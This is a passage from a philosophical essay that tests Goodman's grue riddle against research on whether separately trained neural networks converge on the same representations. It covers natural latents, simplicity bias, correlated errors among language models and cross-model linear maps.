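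None of this shows that the networks would disagree about infrared photographs. The by-products of similar training may be similar, in which case a ratio of four to one could be too low. But justifying a higher ratio would need a premise about the networks' training or the world they learn from, such as that training favours simple solutions or that there are only a few natural ways to sort things. Scores on more photographs of the same kind cannot establish either premise.

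## Whether the causes of convergence also settle new cases

When networks trained separately from different random weights closely match in which photographs they represent as similar, something other than luck must have caused the match. This suggests the best reply to the argument from Goodman, which is that if the same cause also operates on new inputs, we can expect the networks to match on those too. The cause would then supply the bridging premise that the scores do not provide.

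Suppose two thermometers have agreed all winter. If they agree because both contain a liquid that expands with heat, they will probably agree in summer too, but if a caretaker has been setting both to the same figure every morning, they may differ once the caretaker stops. The winter readings are the same in either case, so we need other evidence to learn why the thermometers agree.

A proposed cause of convergence might not make networks agree about inputs unlike any in the sample. Even if it does, it could lead them to the same grue-like concept instead of an ordinary one.

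### Three pressures towards agreement

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that make networks' representations converge. According to their *multitask scaling hypothesis*, fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few. A network that only has to tell apples from buses can represent photographs in many ways, but most of those ways would fail if it also had to judge ripeness, distance and material. As training covers more tasks and more data, fewer suitable representations remain.

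The representations that remain after training plausibly agree on inputs like those in training, but they need not agree on others. Suppose there are ten possible inputs and a concept either applies or doesn't apply to each, which makes 1,024 possible concepts. Each input labelled in training rules out half of the remaining concepts. After eight inputs are labelled, four concepts remain, one for each way of labelling the other two. Broad training helps instead by adding more kinds of input to the training set.

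The *capacity hypothesis* assumes that a best representation exists. A large network can compute more functions than a small one, so it has a better chance of coming close to the best, and two large networks should therefore end up close to each other. If "best" means best on the training inputs, encoders that differ only on other inputs are equally good. Encoders A and B from the earlier example differ only above 3, so they would tie on any training set of numbers up to 3. Extra capacity makes the problem slightly worse, since a larger network has room for the additional neurons that B needs. If "best" means best on everything in the world, there may be no tie, but training never measures that.

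According to the *simplicity bias hypothesis*, deep networks favour simple fits, and larger networks favour them more strongly. Unlike the other two pressures, this one applies to the whole function a network computes, including its values on inputs outside the training set. If a single simplest function fits the data, networks that find it will agree on every input, so this pressure could supply a bridging premise.

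They also mention causes of convergence that have little to do with reality. Researchers often try to build systems that perform and reason like people, and the available hardware suits some designs better than others. Networks could resemble one another for these reasons even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible.

### The proof of a shared kernel

Huh and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised world, networks trained on different kinds of data arrive at the same kernel. A *kernel* is a rule that gives the similarity of any two inputs, like the tables *K* and *L* in CKA. The proof runs as follows:

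1. The world is a sequence of separate events, and each kind of observation, such as images or words, corresponds to the events one to one. No two events look the same, and an observation loses no information.
2. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random.
3. The network does this best if the dot product of two vectors equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often the two observations occur together than chance would predict. This logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI.
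4. Because observations correspond to events one to one, images and words have the same PMI. Both networks therefore reach the same kernel, up to a constant.

PMI(*a*, *b*) is log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))]. Suppose it rains in 10 per cent of moments and umbrellas appear in 10 per cent. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in 1 per cent of moments. If they coincide in 4 per cent instead, their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. In the idealised world, the word "umbrella" accompanies the word "rain" exactly as often as pictures of umbrellas accompany pictures of rain. CKA subtracts averages, which removes the constant, so the CKA between the two networks would be exactly 1.

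Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof strictly holds only for one-to-one observations. A caption leaves out most of a picture, and it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". But they did test the idea on colours. Some networks learned from how often colours occur together in images, and others learned from text. Both arranged the colours in roughly the way people perceive them. This is good evidence that two media can lead to the same arrangement, at least for things that both contain.

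The formula gives zero divided by zero for an event that never happens, so the proof assigns it no place in the kernel. Other events are possible but did not occur during training. The proof covers these only because it assumes enough data for the network to match the true probabilities, not just the frequencies in its training set. For emeralds, knowing the true probabilities would include knowing how often unexamined ones are green.

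### Simplicity in the network's own terms

The evidence that networks favour simple functions is fairly strong. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) compares networks with stronger and weaker preferences for simplicity. Those with the stronger preference did much better when the function they had to learn was simple, but their advantage shrank as the function became more complex. Weakening the preference even modestly could make performance much worse.

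However, a preference for simplicity leads to good predictions only if the world is simple in a similar sense. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) makes this point and adds that the preference will probably do harm when the data are closer to random. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training networks.) The 2023 paper instead starts from the networks' success. It suggests that because networks succeed on so many scientific problems, their preferences must reflect something deep about the natural world. The inference is reasonable, but like Quine's appeal to natural selection, it generalises from past successes.

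Goodman would also ask which language we use to measure simplicity. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* compares a grue speaker to someone whose programming language has no multiplication, only the function *F*(*x*, *y*) = 17*x* − *y* − *x*² + 2*xy*. Multiplication is still possible, because *xy* = (*F*(*x*, *y*) + *F*(*x*, *x*) − 33*x* + *y*) / 2, but it is awkward. The essay recommends comparing languages by how quickly descriptions lengthen as problems get larger. This is useful for some languages, but translating between "green" and "grue" adds only a fixed number of words, so descriptions lengthen at the same rate in both vocabularies.

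With neural networks, the choice of language is less arbitrary, because a network's design and the format of its inputs help determine which functions it learns easily, whatever words we use. For example, two teams could each use a single artificial neuron of the same design. The neuron multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs yes if the total is above zero. One team's inputs are the numbers *g* (1 for green, −1 for blue) and *s* (1 for examined before *t*, −1 otherwise) from the earlier example. The other team's inputs are *s* and the product *gs*.

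Both teams start with every weight at zero and train on equal numbers of green and blue stones, all examined before *t*. The correct answer is yes for the green ones. Since *s* is always 1 in training, *gs* equals *g*, so the two neurons receive the same numbers and end up with the same weights, which are positive for the first input and zero for the second.

| Stone | First neuron receives | It answers | Second neuron receives | It answers |
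|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, examined before *t* | 1, 1 | yes | 1, 1 | yes |
| Blue, examined before *t* | −1, 1 | no | −1, 1 | no |
| Green, first examined after *t* | 1, −1 | yes | −1, −1 | no |
| Blue, first examined after *t* | −1, −1 | no | 1, −1 | yes |

The first neuron has learned "green" and the second has learned "grue". Neither could have learned the other's concept, because a single neuron cannot multiply its inputs. Each found a simple function of the numbers it received. If a hundred teams each trained a neuron on *gs* and *s*, all the neurons would learn "grue" and agree about every stone, including those examined after *t*.

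A shared preference for simplicity can be a good reason to expect similar networks to agree about new inputs, but whether they agree on an ordinary concept depends on what is simple for them. Cameras record something close to *g* and do not record whether anyone examined a stone before *t*, which counts against an image network learning the original grue. This counts less clearly against concepts that treat infrared photographs differently, because infrared and ordinary photographs differ in their pixels.

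Solomonoff induction is a theoretical method of prediction that gives more weight to shorter computer programs. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that every predictor favours simplicity on *some* measure of description length. So saying that networks favour simplicity explains little until someone identifies the measure and shows that it suits the problem.

### The natural latents theorem

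According to John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, convergence happens mainly because the world makes some abstractions so useful that very different minds will come to use them. An abstraction is a short summary that keeps what is useful for prediction. For example, the temperature of a gas summarises the motion of an enormous number of molecules.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when this must happen. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Each model explains the observations by means of a *latent*, a quantity that the agent infers instead of observing directly. The theorem uses three conditions:

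- *Agreement on observables*: Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every possible combination of observations.
- *Mediation*: for someone who knows the latent, one observation gives no further information about the other.
- *Redundancy*: each observation is enough by itself to work out the latent.

A latent that meets the last two conditions is a *natural latent*. Temperature, for example, is a natural latent for two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium. One can measure it in either part, and given the temperature, the molecules in one part provide no further information about those in the other.

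If the agents agree on observables and Alice's latent is natural, then Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob uses that meets the mediation condition. Each observation reveals Alice's latent, so the observations share that information, and mediation requires Bob's latent to contain all the information they share. Only a natural latent gives this guarantee. Bob could use either the first observation or the second as his latent, since each trivially meets the mediation condition, and Alice's latent can be a function of each only if each observation reveals it.

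This result is strong because it does not depend on how either agent is built or trained. But natural latents do not always exist, and in practice most are approximate. In an example from the paper, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes the median, and does the same with another thousand flips. She can nearly always infer the median of one batch from the other, but if every bias is equally likely beforehand, the medians differ about 2 per cent of the time.

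Agreement on observables is the condition that matters for Goodman's riddle, because "every possible combination" includes observations that nobody has made yet. Suppose Alice and Bob predict the colours of two stones from the same mine, one examined before *t* and the other after. Alice thinks each mine contains stones of a single colour, so she expects two green stones or two blue ones. Bob expects green followed by blue, or blue followed by green. Both views fit all the records from before *t*. Bob's latent, whether a mine is grue or bleen, meets the mediation and redundancy conditions in his model, so it is perfectly natural there. The theorem does not apply to Alice and Bob because they disagree about the pairs.

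Wentworth and Lorell designed the theorem for a problem they trace to Quine, which is that models can make exactly the same predictions and still differ completely inside. The theorem addresses this problem well where natural latents exist. Goodman's riddle is a different problem because it concerns models that fit the same records but make different predictions.

### Similar worlds or similar learners

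*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that systems reach the same abstractions almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. If one of two otherwise identical systems has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, only the first will form a concept of blue. A system with unlimited memory may not need abstractions at all. Abstractions also depend on goals, which the essay illustrates with a game in which a player flips the pixels of a 6 by 6 grid between black and white. A system that scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white will probably form a concept of "top half", while one that scores points for making the inner 4 by 4 square black and the rim white will probably form a concept of "inner square".

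The game also shows how agreement can mislead an observer. Both goals require the same colour for exactly 18 of the 36 pixels, namely the eight in the upper half of the inner square and the ten on the lower part of the rim. Someone who watched only those 18 would see the systems produce identical results.

In the comments, a defender of the hypothesis accepted that systems must live in mostly the same environment, but denied that they need similar senses or goals. The defender argued that capable systems whose goals require general skills should converge, because reasoning that is correct and takes little computation uses the natural abstractions. For example, people cannot see infrared light or radio waves, yet they came to use both concepts. This is a good reply to the example of the cameras. A system that used a grue-like concept would also make mistakes on new inputs, so it would not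 be reasoning correctly about them. But people learned about infrared by building instruments that made it observable. The defence therefore gives much more reason to expect convergence after systems have dealt with the new cases than before.

### When equal outputs force similar representations

Other theorems begin with the networks' outputs. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider networks that give each input *x* a vector *f*(*x*) and each possible output *y* a vector *g*(*y*). The larger the dot product of the two vectors, the more probable the output:

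*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*′))

The sum runs over all possible outputs. Many image classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-3, for which *y* is the next piece of text. If we divide the probability of one output, *a*, by that of another, *b*, the sum cancels. Taking logarithms then gives

log [*p*(*a* | *x*) / *p*(*b* | *x*)] = *f*(*x*)·(*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*))

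If a second network assigns the same probabilities, the right-hand side must have the same value for both networks. Each pair of outputs therefore gives one linear equation connecting the two networks' vectors for *x*. If the outputs are varied enough to give as many independent equations as the vectors have numbers, one can solve for one vector in terms of the other. The two representations then differ only by a linear transformation that is the same for every input. Such a transformation can still lower CKA, even though the representations are closely related.

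Suppose each network represents an input as a single number and the only outputs are "cat" and "dog". If *g*(cat) − *g*(dog) is 2 in the first network and 4 in the second, the first network's number must be twice the second's wherever their probabilities agree.

The equation for an input depends on the networks' outputs for that same input, and Roeder and colleagues note that it holds only for inputs that have positive probability under the data distribution. If two networks give the same probabilities for an infrared photograph, they must represent it the same way, up to the linear transformation. But the theorem does not imply that two networks that give the same probabilities for ordinary photographs will do so for infrared ones.

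Even on observed inputs, similar representations can be guaranteed only if the outputs match exactly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that networks with nearly equal outputs can have very different representations. It constructs two networks that arrange their clusters of inputs in different orders. Lengthening the output vectors makes both networks more certain of the same answers without changing their representations. In a simulation, this reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs (0 when the probabilities are identical) from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average correlation between the representations stayed near zero even after the best linear matching.

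This is possible because the KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely outputs. Suppose one network assigns a picture probabilities of 0.999 for "cat", 0.0009 for "dog" and 0.0001 for "truck", and a second network swaps the last two. The KL divergence between them is less than 0.002, but "dog" is nine times as probable as "truck" in the first network and one ninth as probable in the second. The theorem relies on such ratios.

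Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in networks they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. In one network, the cluster of trucks lay between the cars and the ships, but after retraining it lay between the cars and the horses. The two networks performed almost equally well, but their outputs were not close (the KL divergence was about 1.1). So the experiment shows that networks can perform almost equally well with different representations, but it only indirectly illustrates the theorem, which is about networks with nearly equal outputs.

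They also define a stricter distance between outputs and prove that representations must be similar when this distance is small enough. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations. This gives some support to the capacity hypothesis, although the networks were small and the new inputs came from the same source as the training data.

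### Concepts as convex regions

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts are *convex* regions of a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, brightness or size. If two shades are both green, for example, the shades between them should be green too. Scorzato required the margin of error in a measurement to be convex, rather than the concept itself.

This excludes grue in a space whose dimensions are hue and time. If green runs from 0 to 10 on a hue scale and blue from 10 to 20, a stone of hue 8 first examined a year before *t* is grue, and so is a stone of hue 16 first examined six months after *t*. A stone of hue 12 first examined three months before *t* lies halfway between them, but it is blue and therefore bleen rather than grue.

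But we can choose a different scale, which equals hue for stones examined before *t* and 20 minus hue for all others. On this scale grue always runs from 0 to 10, so it is convex, and green is not. Convexity therefore excludes grue only if we have a reason to prefer the first space. Human colour vision gives people such a reason, but a network has its own space. Many readouts divide that space with a flat boundary and classify everything on one side as positive, and that side is always a convex region. "Apple in ordinary light or pear in infrared" is convex in the network's space if the encoder places infrared pears among the ordinary apples.

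In the comments on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader pointed out that colours that cluster tightly on one standard scale may not do so on another, so natural clusters require a natural space. Another replied that research on natural abstractions uses information theory to avoid choosing a space. If points come from a mixture of two sources, one can often still tell which source each point came from after a reversible distortion of the space.

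The reply is correct, and it removes one kind of arbitrariness. But replacing hue with the altered scale is also a reversible change, and everything examined before *t* falls into the same two groups on both scales. To tell whether dividing stones into green and blue or into grue and bleen predicts better, we need the probabilities for stones examined after *t*.

### Convergence like that of sharks and dolphins

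Jan Kulveit's essay explains convergence by analogy with evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs look alike, although their ancestors did not, because moving fast through water favours one body shape. But the shape also depends on having a spine, which evolved only once. Squid hunt in the same seas without one and look different. Kulveit expects learners to reach the same concepts when they face similar pressures in similar environments, but thinks this agreement may be fragile when the pressures or the learner's design change.

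Some of the pressures toward convergence apply to nearly all learners. Memory and computation use energy, so any learner benefits from compressing what it knows. Describing every atom in an apple would take about 10²⁵ numbers, but for many purposes the apple's position and momentum are enough. Other influences vary more between learners, including their sensors, the size of the things they deal with, and whether they learn from human texts.

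Kulveit's main example of fragility is a classifier that sees an apple as a toaster after someone adds faint noise. Fort and a colleague trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required the same answer at every scale. Fooling these classifiers took changes that people can recognise. To turn a cloud into a mountain, an attack added a dark outline and reused the white of the cloud as snow. Kulveit concludes that human-like visual concepts depend on the design of the network as well as on the pictures. The comparison does suggest that ordinary pictures alone did not determine the concepts, though one successful design does not show which of its features matters. Shi and colleagues prove a compatible result for two simplified kinds of network, in which the training procedure or objective determines which kinds of similarity recur reliably across training runs.

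In reply, a commenter argued that the pressures to predict well and to use resources efficiently are more or less universal, and that Kulveit had not clearly explained how the concepts they favour could differ from natural ones. The pressure for efficiency does work against some grue-like concepts. Encoder B needs extra neurons for its exception, and a network under pressure to save neurons would tend to drop them. But a network needs no extra neurons to keep a faint pattern that already helps it with ordinary photographs, even if that pattern causes errors on other inputs.

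Another commenter suggested training one learner on the answers of another and checking whether both generalise in the same way. This is a better test of shared concepts than a similarity score, because it compares how the learners extend the same examples. But it covers only the new inputs that someone chooses to try.

### Shared data and correlated errors

Agreement among many networks may seem to be evidence even when its cause is unknown, as agreement among many witnesses is. But witnesses' agreement is much stronger evidence if they are independent. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each witness is right 80 per cent of the time. One witness in favour raises the odds to 4 to 1, and three independent witnesses raise them to 64 to 1. If two of the three only repeat what the first told them, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

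Separately trained networks are somewhere in between. They start from different random weights, but many learn from overlapping collections of web pages and pictures, and most have similar designs. Some of their agreement may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. A high score can therefore come from a shared design. Training may still contribute to the agreement, since it may replace one kind of similarity with another.

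Errors are a useful test because two accurate models will agree on most correct answers even if they are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong.

| Set of multiple-choice answers | Models | Expected agreement if wrong choices were random | Actual average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
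| HuggingFace | 349 | 0.127 | 0.423 |
| Helm | 71 | 0.333 | 0.600 |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where they knew it, design. This makes it harder to treat growing agreement among better models as independent evidence.

More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models that judge which of two responses is better. They estimated how many independent judges a group of *n* is worth from the average correlation *ρ* between the judges' errors:

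effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten judges, made from five openly available models with two sets of instructions each, had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right more than 90 per cent of the time on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

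In a benchmark of legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified school pupils' difficulties in mathematics. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between the models was 0.76 to 0.78, but their agreement with the human reference was only 0.52 to 0.60. Before settling on the reference, the two human raters had agreed with each other less than the models did, so part of the gap may reflect how hard the task is.

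It is less clear that shared data cause the shared errors. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that four families of language models make similar mistakes about the features of the world's writing systems, and attributed this to the web text they all draw on. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not compare models trained on different texts. The wrong options on the legal questions were often attractive and might have misled people too. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each item was for the open models, the correlation among the leading models on the main test hardly changed, but they do not claim to know the cause. Correlated errors are a problem for the argument from agreement whatever causes them.

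*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* offers more direct evidence of how data affect agreement. Language models and text-embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for comparison, agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. This pattern is consistent with an error in each representation that is inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word one hundredth as common would have ten times the error. If training data produce agreement in this way, we should expect networks to agree least about things that were rare or absent in their training data.

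Choosing more varied models can make their errors more independent. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of a leading model and an open one had an average correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, although a majority vote of the three models from different companies was still slightly more accurate. Likewise, a match between networks with very different designs and training data would be better evidence than a match between similar networks. But even complete independence would not decide between green and grue, because a hundred gemmologists who had never met would still have examined emeralds only before *t*.

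## How the scores change when the inputs change

Researchers can test whether agreement extends to unfamiliar inputs by running the same networks on them and recomputing the scores. Several groups have done this with pictures, molecules and text. Agreement often falls on less familiar inputs, but sometimes it stays high because the networks fail in the same way.

### From one collection of pictures to another

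The simplest test is to compute the same similarity scores on two collections of images. Laure Ciernik and colleagues did this for vision models in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) to see whether two models that are relatively similar on one collection are also relatively similar on another. They found that these similarities "rarely transfer from one dataset to another", so a ranking of model pairs based on holiday photographs may poorly predict their ranking on another kind of picture.

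How well the similarities carried over depended mainly on the models' training objective, the task they learn to perform, and less on their design and size. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, resembled one another less on any single collection than models trained on captioned images did. But their similarities to other models stayed much the same from one collection to the next. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that models with no fixed categories to learn may develop representations that suit more kinds of image.

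Even if the scores were perfectly consistent in this sense, the models could still agree less on the new inputs. Suppose three pairs of models score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on photographs of objects, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 on satellite pictures. The first set of scores predicts the second exactly, but each pair's score is halved.

### Molecules unlike the training data

Chemistry allows a sharper test because researchers know fairly well what each model trained on. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Many of them predict a structure's energy from the positions of its atoms. Most of these had trained on OMat24, a collection of inorganic materials. The molecules in another collection, OMol25, were unfamiliar to them. Many of those molecules are large and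 complex, and some are biological. The team ran the models on 50,000 structures from each collection and compared the representations in the last layer before the readout.

The results on the familiar materials fit the Platonic hypothesis well. The more accurately a model predicted energies, the more its representations resembled those of the best model, UMA Medium. The less accurate models didn't resemble the best model or one another. Training data affected this resemblance more than design did. For example, models with the eSEN design trained on OMat24 were closer to models of a different design also trained on OMat24 than to eSEN models trained on another dataset.

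On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models predicted badly, yet their representations contained much the same information. The representations now clustered by model design instead of by training data. Edamadaka and colleagues describe this as a collapse onto representations that lack the information needed to describe complex molecules. In an earlier example, two imagined networks put every infrared photograph in one tight cluster, far from everything else. The molecules seem to be a milder case of this, since the models placed them in their own region, well away from the materials.

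Whether agreement actually rose on the unfamiliar molecules depends on the score. By CKNNA, the hybrid of CKA and nearest neighbours that Huh and colleagues had tried, agreement was higher on the familiar materials. By two other scores, it was higher on the unfamiliar molecules. One of these, distance correlation, compares the distances between all pairs of structures. The other, *information imbalance*, works as follows:

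1. For each structure, find its nearest neighbour in model A.
2. In model B, rank all the other structures by their distance from the same structure, and note the rank of A's nearest neighbour.
3. Average these ranks over all *n* structures and multiply by 2/*n*.

The result is close to 0 if A's nearest neighbours are also very near in B, and about 1 if their ranks in B are random. The result from B to A can be different, which happens when one model's representations contain information the other's lack.

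The scores can disagree because CKNNA counts only closer neighbours than information imbalance does. Suppose nearest neighbours in A have an average rank of 500 in B. With 50,000 structures, the information imbalance is only 0.02, which counts as almost identical information. But CKNNA, as Edamadaka and colleagues used it, considers only the 25 nearest neighbours, far fewer than 500. Models can therefore share a rough arrangement of the unfamiliar molecules but few close neighbours.

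Edamadaka and colleagues plot the comparison between the two collections without average scores, so it is hard to judge how large the change was. The collections also use different physical approximations to calculate the correct energies, which may explain some of the models' errors on the molecules.

A third collection, QM9, contains much smaller molecules, which were also unfamiliar to the models trained on materials. Here the more accurate models did resemble the best one more closely, as measured by distance correlation. The exception was MACE-OFF, which predicted energies well but had little in common with the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues think its solution works only for a narrow range of molecules, since the best model on QM9 does much better than MACE-OFF on a broader test. The training data may also matter, since MACE-OFF was trained on molecules and most of the others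 were trained on materials.

Between them, the three collections give every combination of agreement and accuracy:

| | Accurate predictions | Inaccurate predictions |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Strong models on familiar materials | Nearly all models on unfamiliar molecules (by two of the three scores) |
| Low agreement | MACE-OFF and the other strong models on small molecules | Weak models on familiar materials |

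*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* argues that we can hardly expect meaningful agreement on inputs far from the training data, and notes that other researchers have used this idea to detect such inputs. A fall in agreement may well be a useful warning, but the collapse on OMol25 shows that agreement can also stay high on inputs the models handle badly.

### Word lists and invented words

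Researchers can control the inputs more finely with language models, because they can change one aspect of a sentence and keep the rest. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 openly available models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to about seven billion parameters. For each model, they measured the distance between every pair of sentences and ranked the pairs from closest to farthest. Their score is the correlation between two models' rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and averages 0 if they are unrelated.

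The experiment started with 750 sentences written by people and altered them in three ways. A word list keeps the nouns, verbs and other content words, but drops the grammatical words and shuffles the order. Another version keeps the grammar but replaces the content words with invented ones of similar length and spelling, so "The doctor opened the window" might become "The dacter apined the wendow". The last version shuffles only the invented words. In each case, both models read the same altered text.

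| What both models read | Real content words? | Sentence structure? | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with one invented word | All but one | Yes | about 0.48 |
| Word lists | Yes | No | 0.38 |
| Sentences with invented content words | No | Yes | 0.34 |
| Lists of invented words | No | No | 0.31 |

Unaltered sentences gave the highest agreement, slightly above the first row. The models therefore agree less as the text becomes less like ordinary language. The order of the last three rows is less certain, because their scores were closer together when Wu and Khosla used texts from an earlier brain study.

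Agreement is as high as 0.31 on lists of invented words, which is perhaps more surprising because these lists mean nothing. One possible reason is that each real word was always replaced by the same invented word, so two lists shared an invented word whenever their original sentences shared a content word. Models could match these words without understanding anything. If they did, some of the agreement on ordinary sentences may also have little to do with shared concepts.

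As described earlier, language models and text-embedding models also agree less about rare English words than about common ones. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* measured this on groups of 500 words, moving from the most common to the less common. Rare words differ in other ways too; for instance, models split them into several pieces more often. But the decline persisted among words that every model reads as a single piece, and among nouns, verbs and adjectives taken separately. This makes it more likely that the models agree less because they have seen the words less often.

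Other results are more consistent with the expectation that models agree widely. Wu and Khosla also tested sets of 50 sentences that had something in common. Average agreement was 0.50 for sentences that expressed the same proposition in different words, compared with 0.48 for a varied sample. It was 0.52 for different phrasings of the same task and 0.44 for sentences that kept the same relationships but changed the people or things. Agreement on varied text therefore does not come only from obvious differences of topic, such as cooking versus football. Agreement was lowest, at 0.33, for sentences with the same grammatical form but different content.

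A set of sentences can also be narrow because the models place the sentences close together. On ordinary web text, agreement was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but it fell to about 0.10 when Wu and Khosla counted only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest 0.5% in either model. Two models can therefore agree well on how a large sample is arranged but poorly on the relative distances between very similar sentences.

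### Changing the text for one model only

In another set of experiments, Wu and Khosla altered the text for only one of the two models. They kept model A's distances between the original sentences. In model B, they measured the distance from each original sentence to the altered version of every other sentence. If B represents the altered sentences much like the originals, the score hardly changes. A large drop means that the alteration moved B's vectors in a way that affects the agreement.

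| Change to what model B reads | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase with the same meaning | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| The same words in random order | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| The content words alone, in random order | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| A change of logical scope | 0.43 | 0.18 |

A change of logical scope here means adding or removing a negation, as when "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" becomes "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel". By contrast, agreement barely changed when "The president advised the doctor" became "The doctor advised the president". Reversing the order of two sentences, or changing which noun goes with which clause, also made little difference.

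The fall from 0.43 to 0.18 shows that B's representation changes when the logic of the sentence changes. It does not show that the models disagree about negated sentences, since they were never both given them. The word-list results illustrate the difference between changing one model's input and changing both. Agreement was 0.21 when one model was given the list and the other the sentence, but 0.38 when both got the list. These two figures come from different sets of sentences, so the comparison is rough.

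This method helps with Goodman's complaint that a similarity score does not show in what respect two things are alike. The agreement depends partly on negation and hardly at all on who advised whom. When sentences differ in who advised whom, the agreement seems to rest mostly on the words they share. Two models could therefore agree closely even if neither model's representation clearly distinguished the president's advice from the doctor's.

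The models may still distinguish the two, because Wu and Khosla averaged the vectors for all the words in a sentence, and the individual vectors may retain information about who did what. Negation may also not be the only cause of the large drop. Replacing "nobody" with "a person" changes the words as well as the logic, and Wu and Khosla accept that their alterations may change several properties at once. But the gap grows towards the middle of the network, which would be surprising if it came only from the difference in wording.

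### Maps that carry over to other texts

The best evidence that a match between models extends beyond the inputs used to find it comes from testing a linear rule that converts model B's vectors into model A's. Unlike a similarity score, such a rule makes a prediction for every input, so we can fit it on one kind of text and check whether it works on another.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, tried this with text-embedding models from Google, OpenAI and others. They trained a simple classifier on model A's vectors for a task such as sorting news stories by topic. They then fitted a linear map from model B's vectors to A's, using general text from Wikipedia and IMDB and no labelled examples from the task. Finally, they used this map to convert B's vectors for the news stories and gave the results to A's classifier without retraining it. They tested three pairs of models on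 four tasks.

| Task | Chance | A's own vectors | B's vectors, map fitted on general text | The same, with 128 texts from the task added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics of news stories) | 25 | 92.1–93.4 | 71.4–85.9 | 88.2–89.2 |
| DBpedia (types of encyclopedia entry) | 7 | 99.1–99.2 | 53.5–79.6 | 94.1–96.5 |
| TREC (types of question) | 17 | 95.4–96.6 | 57.6–65.6 | 81.0–87.4 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 33 | 62.4–77.6 | 44.5–64.0 | 48.9–72.9 |

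The figures are percentages of correct answers, and each range covers the three pairs of models. Every pair did better than chance on every task, using a map fitted only on general text. In 8 of the 12 cases, the pair's score also beat that of a classifier trained from scratch on 64 labelled examples. The map should have failed if the relation between the models' representations had been quite different for news stories and for general text. These results are therefore evidence that the relation extends to new inputs. A high similarity score on the general text alone would not have provided that evidence.

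The transfer was also far from complete on TREC, where accuracy was at least 30 percentage points lower than with A's own vectors. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relation between the models is largely independent of the task, but this describes the AG News results better than the TREC results. Adding 128 texts from the task to the data used to fit the map closed much of the gap, which suggests that general text had left part of the relation undetermined.

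DBpedia's entries come from Wikipedia, so for that task the general text was partly of the same kind as the test material. The other three tasks use different texts, but all of this material is probably familiar to the models, since commercial embedding models have almost certainly trained on encyclopedia articles, news and questions. The experiment therefore moves, at most, from one familiar kind of text to another, and doesn't test the map on an unfamiliar kind of input.

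Gorbett and Jana also connected two models that generate text, by converting vectors from the last layer of a Qwen model and passing them to the output step of a Llama model. The hybrid answered 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, as many as Qwen did on its own and more than Llama's 58. Maps between layers a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the models gave no correct answers. Gorbett and Jana conclude from this that the models share an output format but not a way of reasoning. That may be too strong, because the converted vectors seem to have gone straight to the output step, which is designed for vectors from the last layer. Vectors from the middle layers would then be likely to fail even if the models' middle layers match.

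### Inputs that divide networks

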